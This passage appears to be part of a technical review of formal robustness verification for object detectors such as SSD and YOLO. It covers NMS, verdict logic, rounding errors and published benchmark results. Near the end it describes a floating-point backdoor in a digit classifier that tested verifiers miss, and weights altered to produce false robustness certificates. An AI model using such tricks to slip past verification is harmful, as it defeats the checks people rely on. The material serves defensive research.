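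Deletions also affect one another. Suppose three boxes of the same class run horizontally from 0 to 10, from 3 to 13 and from 6 to 16, with the same top and bottom edges. Neighbouring boxes have an IoU of 7/13, about 0.54, and the outer two have an IoU of 4/16 = 0.25. Let η be 0.45 and let the scores be 0.60, 0.79 and 0.80 from left to right. NMS keeps the right box and deletes the middle one, so the left box survives. If the middle score rises to 0.81, NMS keeps the middle box and deletes the other two. A change of 0.02 in one score therefore reduces the output from two boxes to one and removes the box that previously ranked first.

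The original SSD produces 8,732 boxes, which form about 38 million pairs. A verifier can discard every box that cannot reach the minimum score, but many boxes may remain if the score bounds are loose.

### A sound check for a surviving detection

Liu, Chi and colleagues avoid most of this work because they only need to show that at least one correct detection remains. They look for one "safe" box that is correct and has a score of at least ι throughout a region containing the network's outputs. Any other box that could remove it as a duplicate must also have an IoU of at least τ with the true box.

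For any output in the region, the proof has two cases. If NMS keeps the safe box, that box is a correct detection. If NMS deletes it, the second rule provides a box that NMS keeps, with the same class, at least as high a score and an IoU of at least η with the safe box. By the condition on rivals, this box overlaps the true box enough to be a correct detection. The proof is short because the second rule always leads to a box in the final output, so there is no need to trace chains of deletions.

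The condition on rivals is necessary even if the safe box matches the true box perfectly. Liu, Chi and colleagues set η to 0.45 and include 0.5 among their values for τ. A rival of the same size, shifted sideways by 36% of its width, has an IoU of 64/136, about 0.47, with both boxes. This is above η but below τ, so the rival can delete the safe box and still fail the threshold itself.

For each predicted box, the method computes the lowest possible IoU with the true box, which counts as zero if the predicted box could have the wrong class or too low a score. It also computes the lowest IoU with the true box among all the other boxes that could cause this one to be removed as a duplicate, or uses 1 if there are none. The smaller number is the overlap that the box guarantees, and the detector's guarantee is the highest of these values across all boxes. For example, if a box has an IoU of at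 least 0.72, but the lowest IoU among the boxes that could remove it is 0.55, it guarantees 0.55. If another box has an IoU of at least 0.60 and no box could remove it, the detector's guarantee is 0.60.

Liu, Chi and colleagues find these numbers with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. The areas involve products of widths and heights, and the maxima and minima in the IoU formula require variables that can only be 0 or 1. They avoid the division in IoU much as Elboher and colleagues do, by checking whether "shared area − t · union" can fall below zero for a trial overlap t. A 17-step binary search over t finds the bound to within 0.00001. The NMS check takes 4.9 seconds on average for each true box, because most predicted boxes can be ruled out beforehand.

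The printed pseudocode appears to check fewer rivals than the definition requires. It lists boxes that certainly have the right class separately from boxes that might have it, and looks for rivals only in the second list. A badly placed box in the first list can also delete the safe box, so an implementation should follow the definition, which covers both lists.

Liu, Chi and colleagues' guarantee is probabilistic because they estimate the region of outputs from samples. The NMS check involves no sampling, so it would give a deterministic proof if bound propagation supplied the region instead. They estimate that even basic bound propagation could need more than 5,000 GB of memory for a YOLO model with 640 × 640 images, but it is feasible for smaller detectors. The output bounds that IoUCert computes for its YOLOv3 models already define such a region, though neither paper combines bounds like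 these with the NMS check. Liu, Chi and colleagues do use deterministic bounds on a small runway network from Cohen and colleagues, but that network outputs only one box, so NMS has nothing to delete.

Brückner and colleagues also cite two other detector verifiers from 2025, one by Chowdhury, Khandelwal and D'Souza and one by Nirala and Sarkar, and say that both were evaluated on toy models that lack the anchor-based structure of real detectors.

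### Excluding extra boxes

A detector can return a false box alongside a correct one, so Liu, Chi and colleagues also adapt their check to "false appearances". The property requires every returned box to have an IoU of at least τ with some true box. For each box that could reach the minimum score ι, the verifier checks that the lower bound on this IoU is at least τ. This test is stricter than necessary because it fails if a misplaced box could reach ι, even if NMS would always delete that box.

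The false-appearance check has no condition on class, so a separate variant covers mislabelled boxes. If a box could reach the minimum score with the wrong class, its IoU with the true box must always be below τ. NMS does not reliably remove such boxes, because it compares only boxes of the same class. For example, if a box labelled "taxiway" coincides exactly with one labelled "runway", NMS will keep both.

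These checks still allow duplicates. Suppose the true box runs horizontally from 0 to 100, and the detector returns one box from 0 to 55 and another from 45 to 100, both with the right class and the same top and bottom edges as the true box. Each has an IoU of 0.55 with the true box, so both are acceptable at a threshold of 0.5. Their IoU with each other is only 0.1, so NMS keeps both.

Requiring more overlap with the true box would rule this out. If two boxes each have an IoU of at least (1 + η)/2 with the true box, the distance inequality given earlier for 1 − IoU implies that their IoU with each other is at least η. NMS then cannot keep both if they have the same class. This leads to a test for exactly one correct box that needs no comparisons between predicted boxes:

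- The largest lower bound on the scores is at least ι and at least τ_class.
- Every box whose upper score bound reaches ι always has the true class, and its IoU with the true box is always at least (1 + η)/2 and at least τ_iou.

The first condition ensures that some box survives with a high enough score, and the second ensures that this box is correct and that no other box survives with it. The test assumes that the detector uses the same score for ranking and for both thresholds.

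With the settings of Brückner and colleagues' SSD model, where η is 0.5 and ι is 0.15, every box that could score 0.15 would need an IoU of at least 0.75. Many detectors would probably fail this requirement, because the anchors around an object often produce weaker, less accurate boxes that NMS deletes. To prove that those deletions always happen, a verifier would have to bound the overlap between each weaker box and the box that deletes it.

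## How the verdicts robust, non-robust and unknown are reached

By this stage the verifier has a list of candidate boxes, each of which could have the highest score on some image in the perturbation set. For each candidate it has a range for the score, a range for the IoU with the true box and, if the bounds are tight enough, a definite class. Brückner and colleagues use this information to assign a verdict of ROBUST, NONROBUST or UNKNOWN.

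### The verdict algorithm

IoUCert's algorithm has five steps:

1. Bound the network's outputs over the whole perturbation set.
2. Find the candidates and combine their ranges. This gives the lowest and highest IoU of any candidate, a lower and an upper bound on the highest score, and the predicted class.
3. Return ROBUST if the lowest IoU is at least τ_iou, the lower bound on the highest score is at least τ_class, and the predicted class is the true one.
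4. Otherwise, return NONROBUST if the highest IoU is below τ_iou, if the upper bound on the highest score is below τ_class, or if the class is wrong.
5. Return UNKNOWN in every other case.

ROBUST requires every candidate to pass, because the verifier doesn't know which candidate the detector will return on which image.

NONROBUST requires every candidate to fail. If the highest possible IoU is below the threshold, the detector returns a badly placed box on every image in the set. The tests on the score and the class work the same way.

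The tests for NONROBUST miss some cases that the ranges could settle. Suppose one of two candidates has the right class but an IoU that is always below 0.5, while the other is well placed but always has the wrong class. The detection is wrong whichever box the detector returns, but none of the three tests is met, because each requires all the candidates to share the same fault. A verifier could catch this case by checking whether each candidate has at least one fault. The ROBUST test has no such gap because it requires all the candidates to meet all the conditions.

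### One failing image or all of them

Write P(x) for "the detection on image x is correct". Three statements are relevant here:

the detector is robust: P(x) holds for every x in X;

the detector is not robust: P(x) fails for at least one x in X;

the bound test for NONROBUST succeeds: P(x) fails for every x in X.

The third statement is much stronger than the second. A detector that fails on only a tiny fraction of the images is not robust, but no sound bound can show that it fails on all of them.

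In most experiments, the bound test cannot prove NONROBUST on the whole perturbation set, because the set includes the clean image and researchers usually choose images on which the detector is correct. Sound bounds must contain the output for the clean image, so the upper bounds on the IoU and the score are at least τ_iou and τ_class, and at least one candidate could have the right class. A NONROBUST verdict must therefore come from a smaller region that excludes the clean image, or from a specific counterexample.

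Branch and bound splits the set into smaller regions. The whole set is ROBUST only if every region is ROBUST, and it is NONROBUST if any region is NONROBUST.

The number of splits depends partly on where the clean image lies. For motion blur, the strength z runs from 0 to ε, so the clean image is at one end and the upper half excludes it. For brightness, α runs from −ε to ε, so the clean image is in the middle. If the verifier splits there, both halves include the clean image, and the bound test needs at least one more split before it can succeed.

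When a verifier splits on neurons, a piece may contain no images. For example, if one neuron receives x and another receives x − 1, no input makes the first negative and the second positive. It is vacuously true that every image in an empty piece fails, so a verdict of NONROBUST on that basis would be a false alarm. A verdict of ROBUST on an empty piece does no harm. The verifier should therefore find an actual image in the piece before it reports NONROBUST.

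### One UNKNOWN with two possible outcomes

In the example below, the perturbation is motion blur with strength z between 0 and 1, both thresholds are 0.5, and both boxes always have the right class. The first row applies to two detectors whose ranges are the same over the whole set but differ once the verifier splits the set at z = 0.5.

| Images | Score of A | IoU of A | Score of B | IoU of B | Verdict |
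|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either detector, z from 0 to 1 | [0.60, 0.85] | [0.55, 0.80] | [0.50, 0.65] | [0.30, 0.60] | UNKNOWN |
| First detector, z from 0 to 0.5 | [0.70, 0.85] | [0.60, 0.80] | [0.50, 0.58] | [0.30, 0.55] | ROBUST |
| First detector, z from 0.5 to 1 | [0.60, 0.72] | [0.55, 0.70] | [0.55, 0.65] | [0.52, 0.60] | ROBUST |
| Second detector, z from 0 to 0.5 | [0.62, 0.85] | [0.55, 0.80] | [0.50, 0.64] | [0.40, 0.60] | UNKNOWN |
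| Second detector, z from 0.5 to 1 | [0.60, 0.62] | [0.55, 0.60] | [0.63, 0.65] | [0.30, 0.45] | NONROBUST |

Over the whole set, A always scores at least 0.60 and B can reach 0.65, so both are candidates. Their combined IoU range is [0.30, 0.80]. The verdict is UNKNOWN because the lower end is too low for ROBUST and the upper end is too high for NONROBUST.

The first detector is robust in both halves of the blur range. In the lighter half, B cannot outscore A, so B's poor position doesn't matter. In the heavier half, B might outscore A, but its IoU is then at least 0.52.

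For the second detector, A scores at most 0.62 under heavy blur and B scores at least 0.63, so the detector always returns B in that half. B's IoU is at most 0.45, so every image in the heavy-blur half is a counterexample, including the fully blurred one. The verifier can therefore stop without resolving the other half.

### Candidates with different classes

The pseudocode for IoUCert lists "disagree(predClass)" among the conditions for NONROBUST, as does a longer version in the appendix. But in the text, Brückner and colleagues assign UNKNOWN when the candidates do not agree on a class, and NONROBUST only when all of them have a class other than the true one. The paper does not define "disagree". The pseudocode matches the text if the function checks whether the prediction differs from the true class, but conflicts with it if the function checks whether the candidates differ from one another.

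Only the rule in the text is sound. In the earlier example, the brightness change α ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, box A has a score of 0.6 + 3α and box B has a score of 0.5 + 3α. Suppose A is labelled "runway", B is labelled "taxiway", both boxes fit the runway well, and τ_class is 0.15. The detector is then correct on every image because A always has the higher score. But the score ranges, [0.3, 0.9] and [0.2, 0.8], overlap, so both boxes are candidates and their classes differ. Returning NONROBUST would be wrong because no counterexample exists. After an UNKNOWN result, the verifier splits the range of α, eliminates B in every piece and proves the detector robust.

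Loose bounds show only that each candidate might have the highest score on some image, so disagreement among the candidates does not justify NONROBUST. It would if each candidate did have the highest score on some image, because at least one of those images would then have the wrong label.

The published results suggest that many NONROBUST verdicts came from specific counterexamples. For brightness changes of up to 1.0, IoUCert reached this verdict for YOLOv2 on all 50 images with 50 branches in total, so it never split the problem. It had also proved the detector robust on all 50 images for changes of up to 0.01, so the clean detections were correct, and the bound test cannot have produced the NONROBUST verdicts if the bounds were sound. Class disagreement could explain them, since YOLOv2 distinguishes 20 classes, but the SSD model has only one object class and shows nearly the same pattern,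 with 50 NONROBUST verdicts from 53 branches for large contrast changes. Venus, the verifier underneath IoUCert, most likely searched for counterexamples before splitting, although Brückner and colleagues do not describe such a search.

### Separate queries for overlap and class

Elboher and colleagues get their verdicts from an existing verifier, α,β-CROWN, instead of writing their own test on the ranges. For misclassification, they combine the overlap and class queries described earlier. The result is Safe if both queries return "Safe" and Unsafe if either returns "Unsafe". This is exact for a single box because the box has to pass both checks on every image.

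The method gives both queries the same time limit and doubles it whenever their answers don't settle the verdict. For example, if the overlap query needs 30 seconds, the class query needs 300, and the first limit is 10, the limits are 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 seconds. If every attempt starts from scratch, the loop takes 760 seconds, compared with 330 for running each query once without a limit. Doubling saves time when one query is very hard and the other has a counterexample. If the overlap query returned Unsafe after 30 seconds, the loop would stop on its third pass, after 130 seconds, even if the class query would have run for days.

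As printed, the loop repeats "until True", which in ordinary pseudocode means it stops after one pass. The completeness proof assumes that the loop continues until it produces an answer and that the underlying verifier is complete. The experiments had a five-minute limit, so the completeness result does not apply to them directly.

An improved version tries the fastest methods first. It searches for a counterexample to each query, then tries to prove both queries with bounds alone, and starts the loop only if both steps fail. Unsafe answers took an average of 0.005 seconds and Safe answers 0.011 seconds. These averages cover only the five smallest and five largest perturbation sizes, where the answer is usually easier to find. They also exclude the queries that timed out (less than 12%).

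Separate queries are not enough to decide an "or" condition, because two boxes can each fail on some image even though at least one of them is correct on every image. In the earlier example of a runway on the border between two grid cells, the left box passes only on darker images and the right box only on brighter ones. Each box's query therefore returns Unsafe with a genuine counterexample, even though no image makes both boxes fail.

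The same logic applies when the competition's file format lists alternative ways for a property to fail. A tool can check each alternative separately, because the property holds exactly when none of them is possible. It must check the conditions within an alternative together, because a single image has to satisfy them all.

A verifier can also combine the conditions into one number. If each condition has a margin that is positive when the condition holds, the smallest margin is positive when all the conditions hold, and the largest is positive when at least one does. However, this adds a layer of minima and maxima, which linear bounds handle imprecisely.

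### What UNKNOWN means

Different works use different names for the same verdicts.

| Work | Proved | Violated | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brückner and colleagues | ROBUST | NONROBUST | UNKNOWN for a region, timeout for an image |
| Elboher and colleagues | Safe | Unsafe | Unknown |
| Kaulen and colleagues, competition | unsat | sat | unknown, timeout or error |
| *No Soundness in the Real World* | true | false | unknown |
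| Cohen and colleagues | certified | none | not certified |

The competition's specifications describe a counterexample, so "unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that no counterexample exists and the property holds.

Cohen and colleagues' method can prove stability but cannot refute it. Their theorem states that the property holds if the lower bound on the IoU reaches the threshold. The property may still hold when the bound is below the threshold, so a certified box accuracy of 60% does not mean that the detector fails on the other 40% of images.

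Loose bounds on the network's outputs are the most obvious cause of UNKNOWN. The verifier can also return UNKNOWN because it computes the ranges separately and loses the connections between them. In the table of two detectors, the first detector's IoU for B falls to 0.30 only under light blur, where B cannot have the highest score. The ranges for the whole set omit this connection, so the verifier has to allow for B having both the highest score and an IoU of 0.30.

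IoUCert keeps splitting UNKNOWN regions, so an image stays undecided only if it reaches the time limit, which was 1,800 seconds for the YOLOv3 experiments.

Verifiers fail to reach a verdict in different ways. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for general software verifiers on 912 tasks. In their basic configurations, 2LS returned "unknown" on 894 tasks, UAutomizer timed out on 754, and ESBMC timed out on 539 and ran out of memory on 211. A longer time limit might help UAutomizer but would probably do little for 2LS.

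An UNKNOWN or a timeout leaves open whether a detector is robust. Brückner and colleagues trained two versions of YOLOv3 with almost equal accuracy but different pooling layers, which shrink the image data between stages. The first version used average pooling, which is linear, and the second used max pooling, which is nonlinear. For brightness changes of up to 0.3, IoUCert reached a verdict on all 50 images for the first version but timed out on 33 for the second. Of the other 17, it proved 15 robust and found 2 non-robust. The second version could therefore be robust on anywhere from 30% to 96% of the images.

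### When splitting is guaranteed to give an answer

Brückner and colleagues state in a theorem that IoUCert is correct, and that it is complete when combined with a branching method. Their proof shows by induction that the algorithm selects the right candidates and combines their ranges correctly. The proof does not address completeness, which requires several further conditions.

Resolving an UNKNOWN verdict depends partly on choosing the right kind of split. For a ReLU classifier, splitting on neurons is enough in principle, because the network is linear once every ReLU is settled and an exact solver can then check the property. IoUCert instead converts the outputs to plain ranges before comparing boxes. In the example with scores of 0.6 + 3α and 0.5 + 3α, the scores are already linear, so there may be no neurons left to split, but their ranges still overlap. If B is badly placed, the verdict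 remains UNKNOWN. Splitting the range of α resolves the case.

Even input splitting may never finish if the detector only just meets a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the lowest IoU on the perturbation set is exactly 0.5. As the pieces shrink, the lower bound approaches 0.5 but may always stay slightly below it. The verifier can avoid this by allowing a small margin, such as 0.001, and stopping when it either proves that the IoU is always at least 0.499 or finds an image where it is below 0.5. One of these must eventually happen if the bounds converge and the search covers every piece.

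*Verisig* (2018), which concerns neural networks that control physical systems, uses a similar idea for networks with sigmoid functions. Relaxing every constraint by a small amount δ makes the problem decidable, meaning that some algorithm always reaches an answer. The paper also proves that the unrelaxed problem is decidable for networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions on their parameters. For networks with more hidden layers, its proof depends on Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that the decidability of verifying networks with sigmoid and similar functions is equivalent to a problem posed by the logician Alfred Tarski, then still open.

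SSD and YOLO use exponentials or sigmoids to turn offsets into boxes, so fixing every ReLU as active or inactive does not reduce an IoU query to linear inequalities. The usual completeness argument for ReLU networks therefore does not apply. This can prevent an exact answer in borderline cases, but it does not affect the soundness of a ROBUST verdict.

### Rounding errors

Everything so far assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) constructs adversarial images that exploit the rounding errors, for networks trained on small images of digits and everyday objects.

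Counterexamples are easier to check than proofs because anyone can run the detector on the image, so Kaulen and colleagues place the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation. But the organisers of the 2025 competition found counterexamples that violated the property on one computer and satisfied it on another. They scored the competition twice, once requiring a strict violation and once allowing an error of one millionth. Under the second rule, 433 "unsat" answers changed from correct to incorrect. Of these, 382 came from SobolBox, which reports "unsat" after sampling fails to find a violation. The other 51 came from four tools that attempt proofs. Kaulen and colleagues list independently checkable proofs for "unsat" answers as a long-term goal.

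Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how often rounding makes a certificate false for image classifiers. The certifier calculates a bound on how fast the class scores can change, and certifies an image if the top class leads by more than the perturbation could remove. Its calculations are exact, but it assumes the network's are too. Murray found false certificates for all three networks tested, at perturbation sizes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the sizes researchers normally use, a search found none among the test images, because the top class usually leads by far more than the rounding error.

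That changed when Murray altered the weights. In the digit classifier, he added a million to every value in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. The two changes nearly cancel in exact arithmetic, but the large intermediate values make the rounding errors about a million times bigger. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. The search found counterexamples for 24 of them. Similar changes produced false certificates for 2.5% of certified clothing images and 7.9% of certified images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of everyday objects.

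*No Soundness in the Real World* describes a more extreme attack. A hidden neuron computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and the result switches a backdoor on or off. The altered digit classifier is 98.11% accurate at one precision and 0.11% accurate at the other. All the verifiers tested missed the backdoor. Another version of the backdoor depends on the order of additions, and in one setup, processing 10 images at once instead of 1 switched it off.

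These experiments all use classifiers. Verifying a detector involves more comparisons that rounding could reverse: a candidate's upper score bound against the highest lower bound, class scores against each other, and the score or IoU against its threshold. An error in the first is potentially the most serious. If the verifier discards a box because its score can reach only 0.6999999 and another box always scores at least 0.7, a tiny error could give the discarded box the highest score, and its IoU might be 0. IoUCert's correctness proof does not model rounding. Requiring a small margin in every comparison would probably be enough for an ordinarily trained detector on known hardware, but a fixed margin would not protect against deliberately altered weights.

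Murray's solution is to calculate how far rounding can move the network's outputs anywhere in the perturbation set, and to require the top class to lead by that much more. The theory only covers activation functions that introduce no rounding, such as ReLU. This excludes sigmoids and the LeakyReLUs in YOLOv3, which can introduce rounding when they multiply negative inputs by a constant.

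## What verifiers have proved about trained detectors

The most extensive complete verification results for anchor-based detectors come from IoUCert. Brückner and colleagues ran it on four trained models, using 50 images for each and varying the type and size of the perturbation. IoUCert returned a definite verdict on all but three of the 5,600 resulting queries. Other researchers have verified detectors that predict a single box, and the annual verification competition includes a small YOLO network.

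### Results for SSD and YOLO

Brückner and colleagues trained three of the four models to detect runways, using the LARD dataset. One is the SSD, which has 11.3 million parameters and takes 128 × 128 images. The other two are versions of YOLOv3-tiny, a reduced form of YOLOv3, with 8.7 million parameters each. One takes 64 × 64 images and the other 128 × 128. The fourth model is the competition's YOLOv2 network, which takes 52 × 52 images.

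For YOLOv3, the overlap threshold was 0.5 and the class threshold was 0.15. Brückner and colleagues list these as training settings but presumably used them for verification too. The experiments ran on one desktop computer with a high-end graphics card.

The table shows how many of the 50 images IoUCert proved robust, with the mean time per image in brackets. IoUCert found all the others non-robust, except for three SSD images on which it timed out at a brightness change of 0.5.

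| Change | SSD | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3, 64 × 64 | YOLOv3, 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness 0.01 | 48 (29 s) | 50 (4 s) | 50 (3 s) | 50 (10 s) |
| Brightness 0.1 | 40 (731 s) | 47 (24 s) | 50 (20 s) | 50 (191 s) |
| Brightness 0.3 | 9 (458 s) | 28 (39 s) | 50 (56 s) | 42 (381 s) |
| Brightness 0.5 | 0 (222 s) | 4 (10 s) | 47 (90 s) | 40 (593 s) |
| Brightness 1.0 | 0 (6 s) | 0 (1 s) | 28 (104 s) | 12 (304 s) |
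| Contrast 0.1 | 42 (359 s) | 50 (9 s) | 50 (16 s) | 50 (168 s) |
| Contrast 0.3 | 30 (886 s) | 48 (33 s) | 50 (39 s) | 43 (350 s) |
| Contrast 0.5 | 14 (743 s) | 36 (36 s) | 49 (59 s) | 40 (429 s) |
| Contrast 0.8 | 0 (4 s) | 0 (3 s) | 49 (115 s) | 35 (571 s) |

The number of robust images never rises as the perturbation grows, either in this table or in the other published results. A sound verifier should produce this pattern when it tests the same images each time, because each perturbation set contains all the smaller ones of the same type.

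Verification usually takes longest for perturbation sets of intermediate size. Small sets need few splits, and on very large ones the verifier often finds a counterexample almost immediately. At intermediate sizes, many images are close to the boundary between robust and non-robust, so the verifier has to split the set many times. The 700 SSD queries took about 56 hours in total.

The SSD is much less robust than the YOLOv3 model at the same resolution. At a brightness change of 0.3, it is robust on 9 images, compared with 42 for YOLOv3. The two models were also trained differently, so this doesn't show that SSD is a worse design. Brückner and colleagues trained YOLOv3 with MixUp, which blends pairs of training images and so lowers the contrast of each, but they mention nothing similar for SSD.

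Two of the SSD's 50 detections already fail at a brightness change of 0.01, which is less than three grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, possibly because the clean boxes on these images only just met the overlap threshold. An image with an IoU of 0.51 counts as correct and can enter the sample, but a very small movement of the box can make it fail.

Both YOLOv3 models are very robust to motion blur. With a blur strength of up to 0.3, IoUCert proved 399 of 400 cases robust, counting both resolutions and all four blur angles. At full strength the results were:

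| Blur angle | 64 × 64, robust | 64 × 64, mean time | 128 × 128, robust | 128 × 128, mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 45 | 91 s | 49 | 433 s |
| 45° | 47 | 101 s | 48 | 450 s |
| 90° | 46 | 87 s | 44 | 368 s |
| 135° | 43 | 91 s | 46 | 452 s |

### Only correctly detected images count

Each model's sample contains only images on which its clean prediction is correct. If a detector is correct on 90% of clean images and robust on 80% of those, it is robustly correct on only 72% of all images.

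This selection also complicates comparisons between models. Brückner and colleagues conclude that the 128 × 128 YOLOv3 model is more accurate than the 64 × 64 one but more vulnerable to perturbations. They measure accuracy by mean average precision, which penalises both missed objects and false detections. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the 128 × 128 model scores 98.8% and the 64 × 64 model 86.6%. The 64 × 64 model probably fails on more of the difficult images, which are then excluded from its sample, so some of its apparent advantage in robustness may come from being tested on easier images.

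The conclusion also doesn't hold for blur. At full strength, the 128 × 128 model is robust in 187 of 200 cases and the 64 × 64 model in 181. The blur kernel is five pixels long at both resolutions, so the blur is stronger relative to the smaller image, covering about 8% of its width compared with 4% for the larger one.

Fifty images is a small sample. If only 94% of a detector's correct detections were robust, all 50 in a random sample would still be robust about one time in 22. A result of 40 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 66% to 90% (95% confidence interval). The large number of queries adds little precision, because most of them test the same images at different perturbation sizes.

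### Changing the network to make it verifiable

Brückner and colleagues replaced the max pooling layers in their SSD and YOLOv3 models with average pooling. Average pooling replaces each small window of values, typically 2 × 2, with its mean, while max pooling keeps only the largest value.

The maximum of two numbers a and b equals b + ReLU(a − b), so the maximum of four numbers takes three ReLUs. A 64 × 64 layer has 1,024 non-overlapping 2 × 2 windows in each channel. Replacing max pooling over these windows with average pooling therefore removes the equivalent of 3,072 ReLUs per channel, any of which the verifier might have to split on.

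Brückner and colleagues measured the effect with the two YOLOv3 versions mentioned earlier, both of which take 64 × 64 images. Each table cell gives the number of robust images, non-robust images and timeouts, in that order.

| Change | Average pooling | Mean time | Max pooling | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness 0.1 | 50, 0, 0 | 20 s | 41, 0, 9 | 970 s |
| Brightness 0.3 | 50, 0, 0 | 56 s | 15, 2, 33 | 1,602 s |
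| Brightness 0.5 | 47, 3, 0 | 90 s | 0, 5, 45 | 1,620 s |
| Contrast 0.1 | 50, 0, 0 | 16 s | 30, 0, 20 | 1,229 s |
| Contrast 0.3 | 50, 0, 0 | 39 s | 6, 0, 44 | 1,751 s |
| Blur 1.0 at 0° | 45, 5, 0 | 91 s | 29, 1, 20 | 1,454 s |
| Blur 1.0 at 90° | 46, 4, 0 | 87 s | 39, 8, 3 | 956 s |

Even at a brightness change of 0.01, where IoUCert proved all 50 images robust for both versions, it took 34 times as long on the max pooling version. For larger changes, the mean times understate the difference because the verifier stopped after 1,800 seconds on any image it had not finished.

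IoUCert's experiment shows that max pooling makes robustness much harder to prove, but the max pooling version is not necessarily much less robust. At the largest perturbation size, across brightness, contrast and the four blur angles, IoUCert found 93 non-robust cases for max pooling and 91 for average pooling. Another 91 max pooling cases timed out, and some of those could also be non-robust.

Replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced accuracy only slightly. Mean average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was 86.6% with average pooling and 86.9% with max pooling. On a stricter measure that averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, the figures were 40.9% and 41.7%. Brückner and colleagues say that the SSD's precision also fell only slightly, but the appendix they cite gives figures only for YOLOv3.

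A proof about the average pooling version does not apply to the max pooling version, because the two are separately trained networks. A developer who wants to rely on the proof has to deploy the average pooling version. This seems a reasonable trade-off for YOLOv3, at least at this small resolution.

Brückner and colleagues kept YOLOv3's LeakyReLU functions and improved how the verifier handles them. A LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant, such as 0.1. When the input can have either sign, the verifier bounds the function between two lines, as it does for a ReLU. The upper line joins the function's values at the two ends of the input's range, and the lower line passes through the origin with a slope between the constant and 1.

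An earlier method always used the constant as the slope of the lower line. IoUCert starts with a slope of 1 if the input range extends at least as far above zero as below it, and with the constant otherwise. For inputs between −2 and 5 and a constant of 0.1, starting with a slope of 1 reduces the area between the two lines from 15.75 to 6.3. The verifier can then adjust the slope during the proof.

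Runways in LARD are often far away and would almost disappear at 64 × 64 pixels, so Brückner and colleagues cropped the images until the runway was at least 10 pixels in size. The results therefore apply to a detector that receives suitably cropped images. A landing system would have to choose the crop before it had located the runway precisely, and the proof does not cover errors in that choice.

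### Detectors that predict one box

Elboher and colleagues verified three detectors that each return a single box. The detectors follow the architecture of Cohen and colleagues, with two or three convolutional layers followed by two or three fully connected layers, but have an added output for the class.

| Dataset | Image size | Parameters, main network | Class accuracy | Mean IoU on test images |
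|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 90 × 90 | 2.0 million | 98.4% | 0.864 |
| Traffic signs | 64 × 64 | 2.0 million | 83.2% | 0.732 |
| Runways (LARD) | 224 × 224 | 16.9 million | one class only | 0.52 |

The runway network has more parameters than IoUCert's SSD, although Brückner and colleagues call detectors of this kind toy models. Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The runway network has only five layers, and its output needs no anchor boxes or selection among candidates.

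Elboher and colleagues tested the first 100 images of each dataset with independent pixel noise at 17 sizes, for a total of 1,700 queries per dataset. They used the α,β-CROWN verifier with an overlap threshold of 0.5 and a five-minute limit. For the traffic-sign detector, the verifier proved that the box stayed in place on all 100 images at noise of 0.0001. At noise of 0.01, it found counterexamples for four images. Both results get worse with a higher overlap threshold.

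Their comparison with interval methods used a smaller set. Their own method solved the most queries in that comparison but gave fewer proofs. The digit comparison has 680 queries, which fits 40 images at 17 noise sizes. The runway comparison has 720 queries in most of its rows, which is not a multiple of 17, so it must have used a different selection.

Version 5 of the paper still contains the error in the runway results noted earlier. The row for the paper's own method has 40 fewer queries than the other rows and 40 fewer solved queries than the text reports, so it probably omits 40 solved queries.

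The 259 runway counterexamples are also hard to interpret, because some may show ordinary inaccuracy instead of sensitivity to noise. Elboher and colleagues describe no step that removes images on which the clean prediction is wrong. The runway detector's mean IoU is only 0.52, so it probably falls below the 0.5 threshold on many clean images, and the verifier would report each of those images as unsafe at every noise size.

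Chowdhury, Khandelwal and D'Souza presented their 2025 set-based verifier at the neural network conference ICANN. According to Brückner and colleagues, it uses ImageStars, which represent a set of images as one central image plus a weighted sum of other images, with linear limits on the weights. The one-parameter sets x₀ + z · r described earlier are a simple case. Convolution maps one ImageStar exactly to another, but an undecided ReLU still requires splitting or approximation.

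Nirala and Sarkar presented a certified runway detector at the image processing conference ICIP in the same year. Brückner and colleagues, who present a competing verifier, describe the method as interval bound propagation without branching, so it cannot refine an inconclusive result. They consider the test networks for both methods toy models, although the title of Nirala and Sarkar's paper mentions YOLO.

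### The competition's detector benchmarks

The annual verification competition tests a weaker property of its YOLOv2 network, with no condition on the overlap with the true box. In 2025 the benchmark had 72 queries and a six-hour limit, or at most five minutes per query on average. Kaulen and colleagues report the following results.

| Tool | Property reported to hold | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
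|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 71 | 0 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 61 | 0 | 11 |
| NeuralSAT | 52 | 0 | 20 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 32 |

NNV's first place calls for some caution because the tool includes a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and its description does not say which benchmarks used it. Results on another benchmark, for image classifiers, suggest that NNV's positive answers were not always proofs. NNV reported that the property held for 190 of 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29. These add up to 219, so the tools contradicted each other on at least 19 queries.

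The organisers' strict scoring penalised neither NNV nor α,β-CROWN for this. When they allowed a tiny numerical error in counterexamples, NNV received 19 penalties on the YOLO benchmark and α,β-CROWN received none. The 61 queries that α,β-CROWN solved are therefore a safer figure for what tools proved about the YOLO network.

No tool found a counterexample for any of the 72 queries, partly because the α,β-CROWN team trained the network on adversarial images and partly because the property is lenient.

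Both the 2025 and 2026 reports appear to give the wrong input size for this network. Their overview tables list it as having between 1 and 308 inputs, but a 52 × 52 colour image has 8,112 values. The same range appears in the row for a benchmark about database and video-streaming systems, so someone probably copied it by mistake.

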